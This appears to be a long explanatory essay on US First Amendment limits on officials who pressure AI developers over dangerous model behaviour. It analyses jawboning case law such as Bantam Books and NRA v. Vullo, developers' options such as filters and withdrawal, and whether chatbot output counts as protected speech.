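# Can the US government warn AI developers about dangerous model behavior without unconstitutional coercion?

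## What a government warning is, and why the Constitution limits it

American AI developers train and release models that can write software, answer questions in biology and search computer code for weaknesses. Some of these abilities are equally useful to attackers, and a federal agency sometimes learns of a danger before the developer does. Congress has passed no general licensing law for such models, so officials mostly deal with developers by talking to them. The First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, allows officials to warn and argue in those conversations but bars them from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully suppress by order.

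Suppose an agency tests a model already on the market and finds that requests worded a certain way get past its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving dangerous help. The model then writes working attacks on hospital software, which weaker tools cannot do. An official who calls the developer about this could inform it of the problem, request a change, threaten it or order it to act.

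The government informs a company when it provides facts, such as the wording of a prompt and what the model produced, and leaves the decision to the company. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who faced government pressure for a decade, gives an older example in a 2023 essay for the Knight Institute. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explain how Covid spreads, she writes, the statement has no particular coercive force, and a social media company can use it when making its own decisions.

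In a request, an official also says what they would like done. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave only a small group of partners access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did so at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

A threat attaches a penalty to refusal. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials at the meeting threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act unless it accepted the military's terms by that Friday. The supply-chain declaration would have forced military contractors to cut ties with Anthropic (Fortune,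 2026). This was clearly a threat, though not a safety warning, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the model's use.

An order invokes legal authority, and its recipient cannot lawfully refuse while it is in effect. On June 12, 2026, for example, the government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both models for all customers.

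These steps run from least to most forceful, but an order is not always the most legally dubious. An order rests on a claimed authority that the company can ask a judge to examine, while a threat can get the same result with no authority behind it and no document to contest. The steps also overlap in practice. Keller notes that a factual statement can carry an implicit threat of liability, as when the Justice Department identifies sources of fentanyl distribution to a platform. The developer's lawyers will want to know who is speaking and what else that person's colleagues could do to the company.

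### What a developer can change

A bookseller who gets a call like this can keep the book on the shelf or take it off. An AI developer has more options, and some of them block much more lawful use than others.

A developer can retrain the model to refuse certain requests. It can also add filters, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers, which watch a conversation and block dangerous questions or answers. OpenAI's filters can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the exchange, and flagged activity can lead the company to examine the whole account. Filters can be aimed at a particular jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) more quickly than retraining can, but they also block harmless requests. After Amazon researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it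 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic accepts some of this overblocking deliberately, setting its filters to catch requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Limiting access, by contrast, leaves the model's abilities unchanged but restricts who can use them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners doing defensive security work. A limited preview delays access for everyone else. OpenAI's preview in June went to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

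The bluntest option is to withdraw a model. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1. Anthropic put the number of users in the hundreds of millions.

A developer could respond to the same warning by adding a filter that annoys some programmers or by shutting the model down for everyone. An official who only describes the danger leaves that choice to the engineers, while one who asks for withdrawal has largely made it for them, perhaps without knowing whether a filter would have been enough.

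### Why officials ask when they could order

Officials may warn a developer informally because it is faster than regulating. A jailbreak can spread as soon as someone posts it, and a federal regulation takes months or years to write, but a phone call can get engineers working on the problem the same afternoon. An informal warning can also be kept secret, while a public order that explained the danger properly would teach it to everyone who read the order. Keller generally wants officials to be more open about their dealings with platforms but accepts secrecy in cases like this, since nobody should publish the web addresses of child sexual abuse material to document a request to remove them.

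Neither reason is enough by itself, because the June directive was both fast and secret. It came three days after the models' release, and the government did not publish it. The larger reason is that few statutes fit. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Using one to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from a commercial AI model had no precedent. The analysis concludes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may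 have only one-off private directives to work with.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order did not fill the gap, because developers take part voluntarily and the details were still unfinished when OpenAI got its request. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic said in its statement on the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set by statute.

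### What the First Amendment forbids

The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech." Courts apply this limit to every branch and level of government, but not to private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public-access cable channels suspended two producers, who sued and lost. The Supreme Court held that the nonprofit was a private body, even though the city had designated it to run the channels and the state regulated it heavily.

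An AI developer is in the same position. It can train its model to refuse any subject, and a disappointed user has no First Amendment claim against the company. That makes the developer useful to an official, because the company can do things that the agency might be unable to do itself.

Officials have wide latitude to speak for the government. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), which built on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted that an official may criticize views forcefully and try to persuade others, but may not use state power to punish or suppress those views. Eugene Volokh (2025), a law professor who was one of the NRA's lawyers in that case, gave a Senate committee an example of a request he considers lawful. In his example, security officials tell a newspaper that a story will get intelligence sources killed, admit that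 they cannot force the paper to do anything, and ask it to drop the story, obscure some details or delay publication. The editors may welcome the information. A warning about hospital software seems similar, as long as nothing in the context makes it coercive. Volokh cautions that people whom the government regulates may hear an official's request as a demand.

A request is not unconstitutional just because no statute authorizes it, so an agency with no power over AI releases can still ask for a delay. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), the law professor Genevieve Lakier reads the *Vullo* decision as barring officials from using threats to get around limits the Constitution places on them. She also explains that much informal pressure is lawful, and that some of it serves democracy by making powerful companies answer to public concerns.

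The rights at stake may belong to the developer, its users or outsiders. The developer may have a right to decide what its model tells people, and it certainly has a right to criticize the government. Users have an interest in asking questions, writing with the model's help and reading its output. An outsider might be a security researcher who has found a jailbreak and wants to publish it. If officials press the developer to close the researcher's account because of that plan, they are targeting the researcher's speech, even though they have not contacted the researcher. The NRA described a similar situation in *Vullo*, where it alleged that a New York regulator pressured insurance companies in order to hurt the gun-rights group.

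These parties do not always want the same thing. OpenAI went along with the June request because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, but it conceded that the process kept its best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. Keller's argument about social media applies well here. A company will often do whatever pleases powerful officials if it has little to lose, so a test based only on whether the company felt forced would leave its users with no protection. She thinks users should have a claim against the government even where they have none against the company. She would still reject most claims where the company independently reached the same view as the officials.

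### Jawboning, from steel to social media

This informal pressure is usually called jawboning. Lakier defines it as the use of informal means to push others, usually private companies, into actions that officials "either cannot or do not want to compel them to take." In her early example, from 1962, President John F. Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold them to an earlier agreement not to raise prices. The legal scholar Paul Verkuil credited that episode with bringing the word into politics.

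The history of the word is less clear. According to ArcaMax's *Today's Word "jawboning"*, "jawbone" meant credit in the late 1800s, people were writing about "jawbone control" by the mid-1950s, and the verb appeared regularly in the media by 1966. Wordsmith's *jawbone* traces the political sense to Lyndon Johnson's administration, after Kennedy's death, so the steel dispute may be better evidence of the practice than of when it got its name. By 1969 the term was familiar enough for William Safire (1969), in *Jawboning vs. Backboning*, a memo from inside the Nixon White House, to mock the practice as government "wagging a finger at business and labor." Time's *The Economy*, from about 1970, used the term for presidential pressure against individual wage and price increases, a strategy that Nixon had given up.

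Wordsmith contrasts jawboning, which relies on talk, with strong-arming, but Kennedy's jawboning involved a good deal of strong-arming. Volokh finds that the word still covers both officials who persuade, helped by the credibility of their office, and officials who coerce by hinting at retaliation. Calling something jawboning therefore doesn't settle whether it is legal.

Government pressure over steel prices raised no obvious First Amendment problem, because a price is not speech. "Jawboning" now mainly refers to officials pressing social media companies to suppress what other people have written, which does raise one. The argument over this grew fierce during the Covid pandemic. An AI model fits neither case neatly. It is a commercial product that can help someone break into a hospital's computers, but it does so by producing text and code.

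Suppose the developer in the opening case withdraws its model after the call, and somebody sues. The first question is whether the call was coercive, meaning that a reasonable person in the developer's place would have heard a threat of punishment or, on some readings, a promise of favor. The second is whether the speech at issue is protected, because working attack code may not get the protection that an essay about computer security gets. The third is whether the government is responsible for the withdrawal even if there was no threat. Officials can involve themselves so deeply in a private choice that the law treats it as the government's own, which lawyers call state action. The fourth is whether the plaintiff has standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A user who lost access to the model would have to trace that loss to the call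 and not to the developer's own judgment. Judges must settle standing before they rule on the other questions, so a lawsuit can end there without a decision on whether the call was lawful.

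## Where persuasion ends and coercion begins

Most of the law on when an official's words become coercive comes from two Supreme Court decisions issued 61 years apart. In both cases, officials got private companies to cut off someone else's speech without ordering them to, and later defended their actions as ordinary advice or regulation.

### The Rhode Island notices

The Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned letters sent by the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which the state legislature created in 1956. The commission could investigate indecent publications and recommend prosecutions, but it could not ban a book or charge anyone with a crime. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that distributed four New York publishers' paperbacks in most of the state, received at least 35 letters, each naming books or magazines that a majority of the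 nine commissioners considered "objectionable" for readers under 18. By January 1960 the commission had listed more than 100 titles, including the novel *Peyton Place*, issues of *Playboy* and some horror comics.

In its notices, the commission thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation and told him that local police had the same lists. In the first notice, it added that the state attorney general "will act for us in case of non-compliance." In another, it explained that cooperation would remove the need to recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to find out what he had done. By then Silverstein had usually stopped taking orders for the listed titles, sent his staff to collect unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. He testified that he did so "rather than face the possibility of some sort of a court action."

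The publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court upheld the commission's letters because Silverstein could legally have ignored them. The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that the notices were "phrased virtually as orders."

Brennan objected mainly that the commission had skipped the safeguards of a criminal trial. At trial, the state would have had to prove that a book was obscene, and obscenity is one of the few kinds of speech the First Amendment does not protect. The commission gave publishers no hearing, and no judge reviewed its lists. It did not explain whether it thought a book was legally obscene or just bad for teenagers. Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several listed books were not obscene. Adults lost access to them too, although the commission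 was supposed to be protecting minors. Similarly, if a developer withdrew a model from everyone because of one dangerous use, people who used it safely would lose access too.

The Court did leave room for warnings. Police may talk privately with a distributor if they genuinely want to help him obey a valid law. The Court did not adopt a stricter rule that, as Lakier notes, the Authors League of America had requested. That rule would have barred officials from circulating lists of disfavored books at all, since a list alone will lead sellers to remove the books.

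Two justices complained that the decision left unclear what was still allowed. Tom Clark, who agreed with the result, wrote that the majority opinion, "as if shearing a hog, comes up with little wool." In dissent, John Marshall Harlan thought a distributor who disagreed with the commission could go to court, and that "a word to the wise" would fix the overbearing letters. Clark's complaint was fair, and lower courts spent the next six decades disagreeing about what the decision required.

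### The guidance letters and the private offer

Maria Vullo, the official in the second case, ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 her department began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association offered its members, and found that it illegally covered intentional crimes. In February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. About two weeks later, according to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. She brought up technical violations unrelated to the NRA and told them the department would be less interested in pursuing these if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's allegedly agreed.

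In April she sent guidance letters to the insurers and banks she regulated. The letters mildly encouraged the companies to review any relationships with the NRA or similar groups and to manage their "reputational risks." In a press release the same day, she urged them to join the businesses that had already cut ties with the NRA. Three insurance firms, including Lloyd's, later signed settlements with her department. They admitted violations, paid fines between $1.3 million and $7 million, and agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programs, even lawful ones.

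The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the NRA's claim. It found the letters even-handed and saw the Lloyd's meeting as normal bargaining over violations that the insurers admitted. The Supreme Court disagreed, 9–0. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must describe conduct that a reasonable person could take, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Because the context included the Lloyd's meeting and Vullo's power to open investigations and extract fines, the letters' polite tone did not defeat the claim. Although the insurance was illegal and Vullo could enforce insurance law, she could not use that power to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy.

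Vullo's offer of leniency did not help her defense. Sotomayor agreed with the federal government that an official who offers to overlook violations in return for compliance is in the same constitutional position as one who threatens to prosecute them.

The Court never found that Vullo did any of this, because it ruled at an early stage, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The decision is therefore authoritative on what would count as coercion but isn't evidence of what happened in the meeting with Lloyd's. Vullo's lawyer, Neal Katyal, called the allegations about Lloyd's false in a statement that the ABA Journal published. The Second Circuit dismissed the case again in 2025.

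### What judges look for

Sotomayor also approved, as a rough guide, four factors that appeals courts already used. The opinion, on FindLaw, gives the Second Circuit's version: the official's word choice and tone, whether the official had regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

Tone by itself is probably the least useful of these. Vullo's letters were polite and the Rhode Island notices were full of thanks, while an official who is furious with a company may not have threatened it. Wording matters more when it doesn't fit the official's job, as when the Rhode Island commissioners wrote as if they could give orders, though they had no power to do so.

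Regulatory authority concerns what the sender could do to the recipient. Sotomayor imagined a small New York group that would worry more about a strongly worded letter from the US Attorney in Manhattan than about one from a school board in another state. But she called an official's power "certainly not dispositive." The Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute anyone, but it sent its lists to people who could make arrests.

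The recipient's reaction helps a judge determine how the message came across. Silverstein's staff going from shop to shop was good evidence, and so was the alleged phone call in which the chairman of Lockton, one of the insurance firms, told the NRA that Lockton had to cut ties or risk losing its New York license. But companies have reasons to deny that anyone pressured them. Lakier describes a 1976 case in which television executives testified that they had adopted a family-viewing policy voluntarily. The trial judge did not believe them, because the records of the Federal Communications Commission's chairman showed otherwise. (An appeals court later set the ruling aside on other grounds.) A nervous company could also hear a threat in a harmless call. The legal test therefore depends on how a reasonable recipient would understand the message, and a real threat can be unlawful even if the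 company ignores it.

The Second Circuit considered a reference to adverse consequences perhaps the most important factor. Such a reference links an official's request to a penalty, and without some link the official has only made a request. Vullo conceded that a threat need not be explicit.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the opinion but wrote separately to warn judges against treating the factors as a checklist. He thought the Second Circuit had gone wrong partly by considering each piece of evidence alone. Judged separately, six polite emails from six agencies might each pass the test, even though a developer that received all of them in one week could reasonably feel threatened.

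Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that proof of coercion doesn't by itself prove a First Amendment violation, because the government coerces people lawfully whenever it enforces a statute. A court must also determine how the coercion harmed someone's speech. That harm was easy to see in the Rhode Island case, where officials pressured a book distributor. But an insurer that drops the NRA doesn't stop it from printing its magazine. Jackson thought retaliation law, which covers punishing someone for protected speech, might suit the NRA's case better.

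Her distinction would matter for AI developers. If officials force a developer to filter what its model writes, the situation resembles the paperback case. If they press a bank to drop the developer because its chief executive criticized the president, it looks more like the insurance case.

### Evasion or force

Lakier sorts the lower-court decisions after 1963 into two groups. In the first, judges asked whether officials had used a threat or a promise to get around constitutional limits on their power. The threat had to be one the recipient could reasonably recognize, but it didn't have to be severe. In the second, judges also asked whether the pressure was strong enough to overwhelm the recipient. The two approaches can be called the evasion reading and the force reading.

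The force reading can be very demanding. In 1997 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a death-row inmate whose commentaries National Public Radio had canceled hours before the first was due to air. Abu-Jamal alleged that members of Congress had threatened NPR's funding. The judge reasoned that Congress controlled only a small portion of NPR's federal money, so NPR could have refused to cancel them, even if the threat was the reason it gave in.

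Lakier thinks this gets the incentives wrong. In 1971 the FCC hinted that radio stations might lose their licenses for playing songs that glorified drugs, and its staff then gave broadcasters a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country pulled them, and some dropped particular artists altogether. The hint was enough because a station lost almost nothing by dropping a few songs, while losing its license would have ruined it. A developer might face the same choice if officials object to a use that matters a lot to a few researchers but brings in very little revenue.

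Four cases, as Lakier recounts them, show how much depends on the choice of reading.

In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to two credit card companies urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified-ads site that he linked to sex trafficking. He cited the federal money-laundering statute. His staff then called to say that he would soon hold a press conference, and that its tone would depend on what the companies did. Both cut off Backpage. The Seventh Circuit ruled against Dart, although he could not prosecute the federal crimes he had mentioned and company executives denied that he had coerced them. The ruling reflects the evasion reading. Under a strict force reading, Dart might well have won, since two large card companies could surely have resisted a county sheriff.

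The Second and Third Circuits reached opposite results in disputes over billboards. In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about a religious group's anti-gay messages. He called the messages unwelcome and reminded the company that it earned "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards there. He had no direct authority over the company and named no penalty, but the Second Circuit let the case proceed because a jury could find that the reminder implied a threat. A test that required actual force would probably have ended the case.

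In *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984), a borough's manager asked Citibank to remove "unsightly billboards" from land the bank hoped to develop, and mentioned that the borough might otherwise turn to legal procedures. The bank agreed, and the bank's manager testified that it wanted to stay in the borough's good graces. The Third Circuit found no coercion. It contrasted the criminal charges threatened against Rhode Island's booksellers with New Hope's threat, which rested on a zoning ordinance nobody had drafted yet.

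Lakier considers *Maxwell* wrong because the letters linked the billboards to the bank's hopes for its land and could hardly have had any other purpose. The evasion reading may not settle the case so easily, because a town can often limit the size and placement of billboards by ordinary law. An official who threatens to use a power she really has, for a purpose the law allows, isn't evading much. But the borough also disliked that the billboards advertised out-of-town businesses, which looks more like an objection to the message. The Third Circuit never decided which motive counted.

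*Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) is harder to classify. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon objecting to its promotion of a book about Covid and vaguely raised possible legal consequences. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Warren, reasoning that Amazon could not reasonably fear that one senator would get the government to act against it. That reasoning fits the force reading. On the evasion reading, Warren's position as a senator would not automatically protect her, and a court would have to examine what she could do, for example through a committee she led. The court might still conclude that a lone senator's letter conveyed no credible threat.

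### Did Vullo choose between them?

Lakier argues, with good evidence, that *Vullo* adopted the evasion reading and cast doubt on decisions like *Maxwell*. The Court accepted a veiled threat and an offer of leniency, and it treated the insurers' compliance as a clue rather than a requirement. But the Court didn't announce any such change. Sotomayor wrote that it "does not break new ground," and she cited *Backpage*, *Okwedy*, *Maxwell* and *Kennedy* without saying that any of them was wrong. She relied on *Kennedy* for the point that a lack of direct authority isn't decisive.

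Lakier acknowledges that judges may read *Vullo* narrowly, and cites the legal scholar Derek Bambauer, who already has. He thought the Court had decided the case on procedural grounds, disappointing commentators who hoped for a framework. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship*, written soon after the ruling, also read it cautiously, concluding that a decision finding officials' tone coercive, without any specific threat, would go well beyond *Vullo*.

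The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA, 2024) wanted the Court to go further than either reading. In a brief supporting the NRA, it argued that a coercion test is too narrow because the First Amendment forbids "abridging" speech and does not mention coercion.

The facts give some support to those who read the decision narrowly. Vullo supervised every company she wrote to and could fine them, so the NRA might have won even under a moderate version of the force reading. The decision still makes the strictest version, in which a company must have practically no choice, very hard to defend. It is less clear how a court should treat a faint hint from an official with little power, as in *Okwedy* and *Kennedy*, and possibly in many warnings about AI.

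### The cost to ordinary regulation

Regulators often send letters about risk. Katyal defended Vullo's as "routine and important tools" for informing the companies that a regulator oversees, and her brief warned that a ruling for the NRA would leave officials unsure of how they could criticize those companies. In 1991, the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled on a letter that a Justice Department commission sent to 7-Eleven and other retailers. The letter said that a witness had named them as distributors of pornography, and it invited them to respond before the commission published its report. Many stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*. The court found no threat and, like Katyal, worried that a broader rule would leave officials "virtually immobilized." In the hospital example, an official's silence could allow an attack that a phone call would have prevented.

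Lakier replies that the rule applies only to officials who attach a penalty or a reward to a demand. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was free to call the NRA a "trash organization" in 2023 because he threatened nothing. An official who worries about being misunderstood can explain her reasons, cite the law she has in mind and say what she has the power to do. The Rhode Island commission did none of this. Lakier accepts that some regulators may keep quiet anyway, but expects this mainly where a jury could believe they meant to suppress speech.

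The Third Circuit raised a separate objection in *Maxwell*, reasoning that businesses naturally want to please their communities. If courts attributed every decision made for that reason to the government, the court said, they would shrink private choice. Lakier answers that the First Amendment protects a company's own judgment about what to publish or carry, but that there is no First Amendment reason to protect its interest in currying favor with officials.

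Her reply is convincing for written guidance, which lawyers can review before it goes out. It is less reassuring for a technical official who finds a jailbreak outside office hours and wants to call the developer immediately. The official can choose her own words carefully, but context also counts, and she can't control what someone in another department told the same company last week.

### One finding, five letters

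Suppose the agency from the hospital example puts its testers' finding in writing. The table's first row gives the finding alone, and each later row shows what the agency might add. Assume for now that the filter would also block some speech that the First Amendment protects.

| Version | What the agency writes | Evasion reading | Force reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | "Here are the prompts and the code that your model produced." | Lawful | Lawful |
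| Requested fix | "We recommend a filter for this technique." | Lawful | Lawful |
| Deadline | "Please have the filter running by Friday." | Depends on context | Probably lawful |
| Licensing powers | "Please add the filter. Our department decides whether your exports need a license." | Probably coercive | Uncertain |
| Contract offer | "If you add the filter, we will favor you for our next contract." | Probably coercive, though disputed | Probably lawful |

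The agency can send the bare finding or the recommendation without much worry, because neither attaches a consequence to refusal. Recommending a filter shows that the agency wants the model to stop writing certain things, but on Lakier's account coercion requires a demand backed by a penalty or a reward. Including the prompts also helps, because the developer's engineers can run the test themselves and decide that the agency is wrong.

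A deadline could come from the danger or from the official. If the agency asks for a fix by Friday because the testers have seen the prompts on a criminal forum and expect attacks by the weekend, it should explain that. Without an explanation, the developer's lawyers will wonder whether the government will penalize the company for missing the deadline. Follow-up matters too, because a call from the testers to check whether the filter works is much less threatening than a visit by investigators.

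The sentence about licenses resembles the reminder in *Okwedy*. It is true and the developer already knows it, so a judge will want to know why the agency included it. If the finding affects whether the model needs an export license, the agency may be giving the kind of legal advice that *Bantam Books* permits, but it should name the rule and explain the connection. Otherwise, a judge who follows the evasion reading would probably see a threat. On the force reading, the result depends on how real the danger is. New Hope's undrafted zoning ordinance was too weak to count, but a developer that watched the government use export controls to cut off foreign users in June 2026 would have good reason to take the sentence seriously.

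The contract offer is the hardest of the five. In *Vullo*, the Court treated a promise of leniency as coercive, but that promise was to spare Lloyd's some of the penalties it already faced. A developer that turns down a new contract is no worse off. Lakier reads the decision as covering promised benefits in general. A more cautious judge could point out that Sotomayor's test requires a threat of adverse government action, and limit the ruling to offers that spare a company some harm. The terms would also matter. An agency that wants a filter on the copy of the model it is buying is acting like any other customer, but if the contract depends on what the model tells everyone else, the agency is using public money to change what the public can read. And if the developer already depends on government contracts, it may take the offer as a warning that it could lose them.

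If any of these letters contained a threat, the official's concern for hospitals would not excuse it. Rhode Island also had a worthy goal, and Harlan dissented partly because he thought the majority gave it too little weight.

If the letter comes from a security agency, the developer will take it more seriously, and Sotomayor's opinion allows a judge to consider that. The Fifth Circuit went further in 2023 and treated even polite FBI requests to social media companies as coercive because the FBI is a law enforcement agency. Lakier considers that inconsistent with *Vullo*, under which an official's power is relevant but cannot decide the case alone. In her view, a security agency can send the bare finding or the recommendation as safely as anyone else. The sender matters most when the letter sets an unexplained deadline, because a developer may ignore a date set by a testing laboratory but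 probably not one set by investigators.

Security agencies also differ in what they can do to a company. The FBI can investigate a developer, while an agency that only gathers foreign intelligence may have no direct power over it. That difference shrinks if the intelligence agency sends a copy of its letter to the department that issues export licenses, much as Rhode Island's commissioners sent their lists to the police. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the developer cannot check the finding if the agency cannot share the prompts or explain how it found them. The developer then has only a request from a powerful sender.

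## Which model behavior is protected speech

Whether officials can threaten a developer into installing the hospital filter depends partly on what the filter would block. The rule against coercion bars officials from using threats to get around constitutional limits, so it applies most strongly when a direct order would be unconstitutional. If Congress could constitutionally ban models from writing ransomware, a developer would have a much weaker objection to an official threatening it with such a ban.

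Officials still aren't free to threaten companies over unprotected material. Some of the books on Rhode Island's lists may have been obscene, but the commission lost because it had used letters and police visits in place of a trial. An agency that threatens to block a release it has no authority over may also be violating the statutes that define its powers. And the government can't use an unprotected category as a pretext for suppressing an opinion. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court assumed that pharmacy records were a "mere commodity" but still struck down a law against selling them to certain buyers. The Third Circuit explained in a 2026 case about printable guns that the *Sorrell* law was viewpoint discrimination, meaning it targeted speech because of the opinion expressed.

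Courts have not settled how to classify a chatbot's answer under the First Amendment. Lawyers have described it as the developer's expression, as information that users have a right to receive, and as product output that isn't speech.

### What the developer chose

Developers rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop large social media companies from removing or burying certain posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws might apply to. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own rules, and that a state can't override those rules just to make the debate more balanced. According to the technology blog Techdirt, the judge in the Florida case, Robert Hinkle, again treated content moderation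 as protected in June 2026 but declined to decide the case without a trial.

AI developers make similar choices. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, the industry group that brought *Moody*, listed several: the data that goes into a model, whether the model has a sense of humor, and how firmly it pushes back when a user seems to be wrong. Some developers write their choices down. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it in training to shape how Claude behaves. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that regulating what such documents contain "hits the First Amendment." That seems right for the document itself, because people wrote it to set out values, and an official who dictated its wording would be setting the company's editorial policy.

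A developer's free speech claim is weaker when nobody chose the output. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove hateful posts. She left the question open. A company that deliberately trains its model to refuse a request has probably made such a choice. A false accusation that the model made up probably doesn't reflect one, because nobody at the company decided to make it. The claim is weaker still if a jailbreak gets the model to write code for attacking a hospital. The developer's safeguards were supposed to block exactly that code, so the company can hardly call it its message.

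### What the user wants to read

Users' right to read a model's output doesn't depend on anyone having intended what it says. Barthold pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though he has no First Amendment rights himself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court similarly relied on the rights of American recipients, not foreign publishers, when it struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

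A chatbot company made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, after her teenage son Sewell killed himself. He had allegedly fallen in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The company replied that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer.

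The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Character AI picked an awkward argument by talking only about listeners. In Goldman (2025), *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he explains that this lets the company avoid claiming to be the publisher, a claim that would hurt it in a defamation suit. But the listener in this case was a boy who was allegedly addicted to the chatbot's output.

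### Output as a product

Conway let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought it had not explained how the two were alike, or why "words strung together" by a language model were speech. She also allowed product liability claims, as long as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content.

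Supporters of this approach stress that a model does not intend to communicate anything. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that the outputs lack human intent and come from statistical methods applied to training data. Garcia's lawyers cited an earlier ruling about a talking cat named Blackie, which they read as requiring the speaker to be a person. The court in that case had joked that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself," according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

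Goldman considers the cat irrelevant because the defendants were companies, which have rights, and nobody claimed that the chatbot had rights of its own. He calls Conway's doubt about whether strings of words are speech plainly wrong, because speech consists of stringing words together. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, similarly objects that the judge presumed the output was not expressive and overlooked several people whose rights were at stake.

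Goldman and FIRE have the better argument about ordinary prose. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the case against rent control receives ideas, as they would from an encyclopedia, and a state probably could not ban the explanation because software wrote it. Goldman is less convincing when he denies that a court can separate an app's defects from its content. He is right that a chatbot's manner of talking is hard to separate from what it says, but a court could easily describe a missing age check without quoting any conversations. He also argued that the government could not require age checks online. About a month later, the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for pornography sites, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media, according to Techdirt, which disapproved of the ruling.

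Conway's order does not bind other judges, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance. Later that month, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a defamation suit over false statements by Google's chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she thought ordinary defamation precedents governed the early stages of the case. Defamation law concerns statements published to other people, so it fits poorly with the idea that chatbot output is only the operation of a machine.

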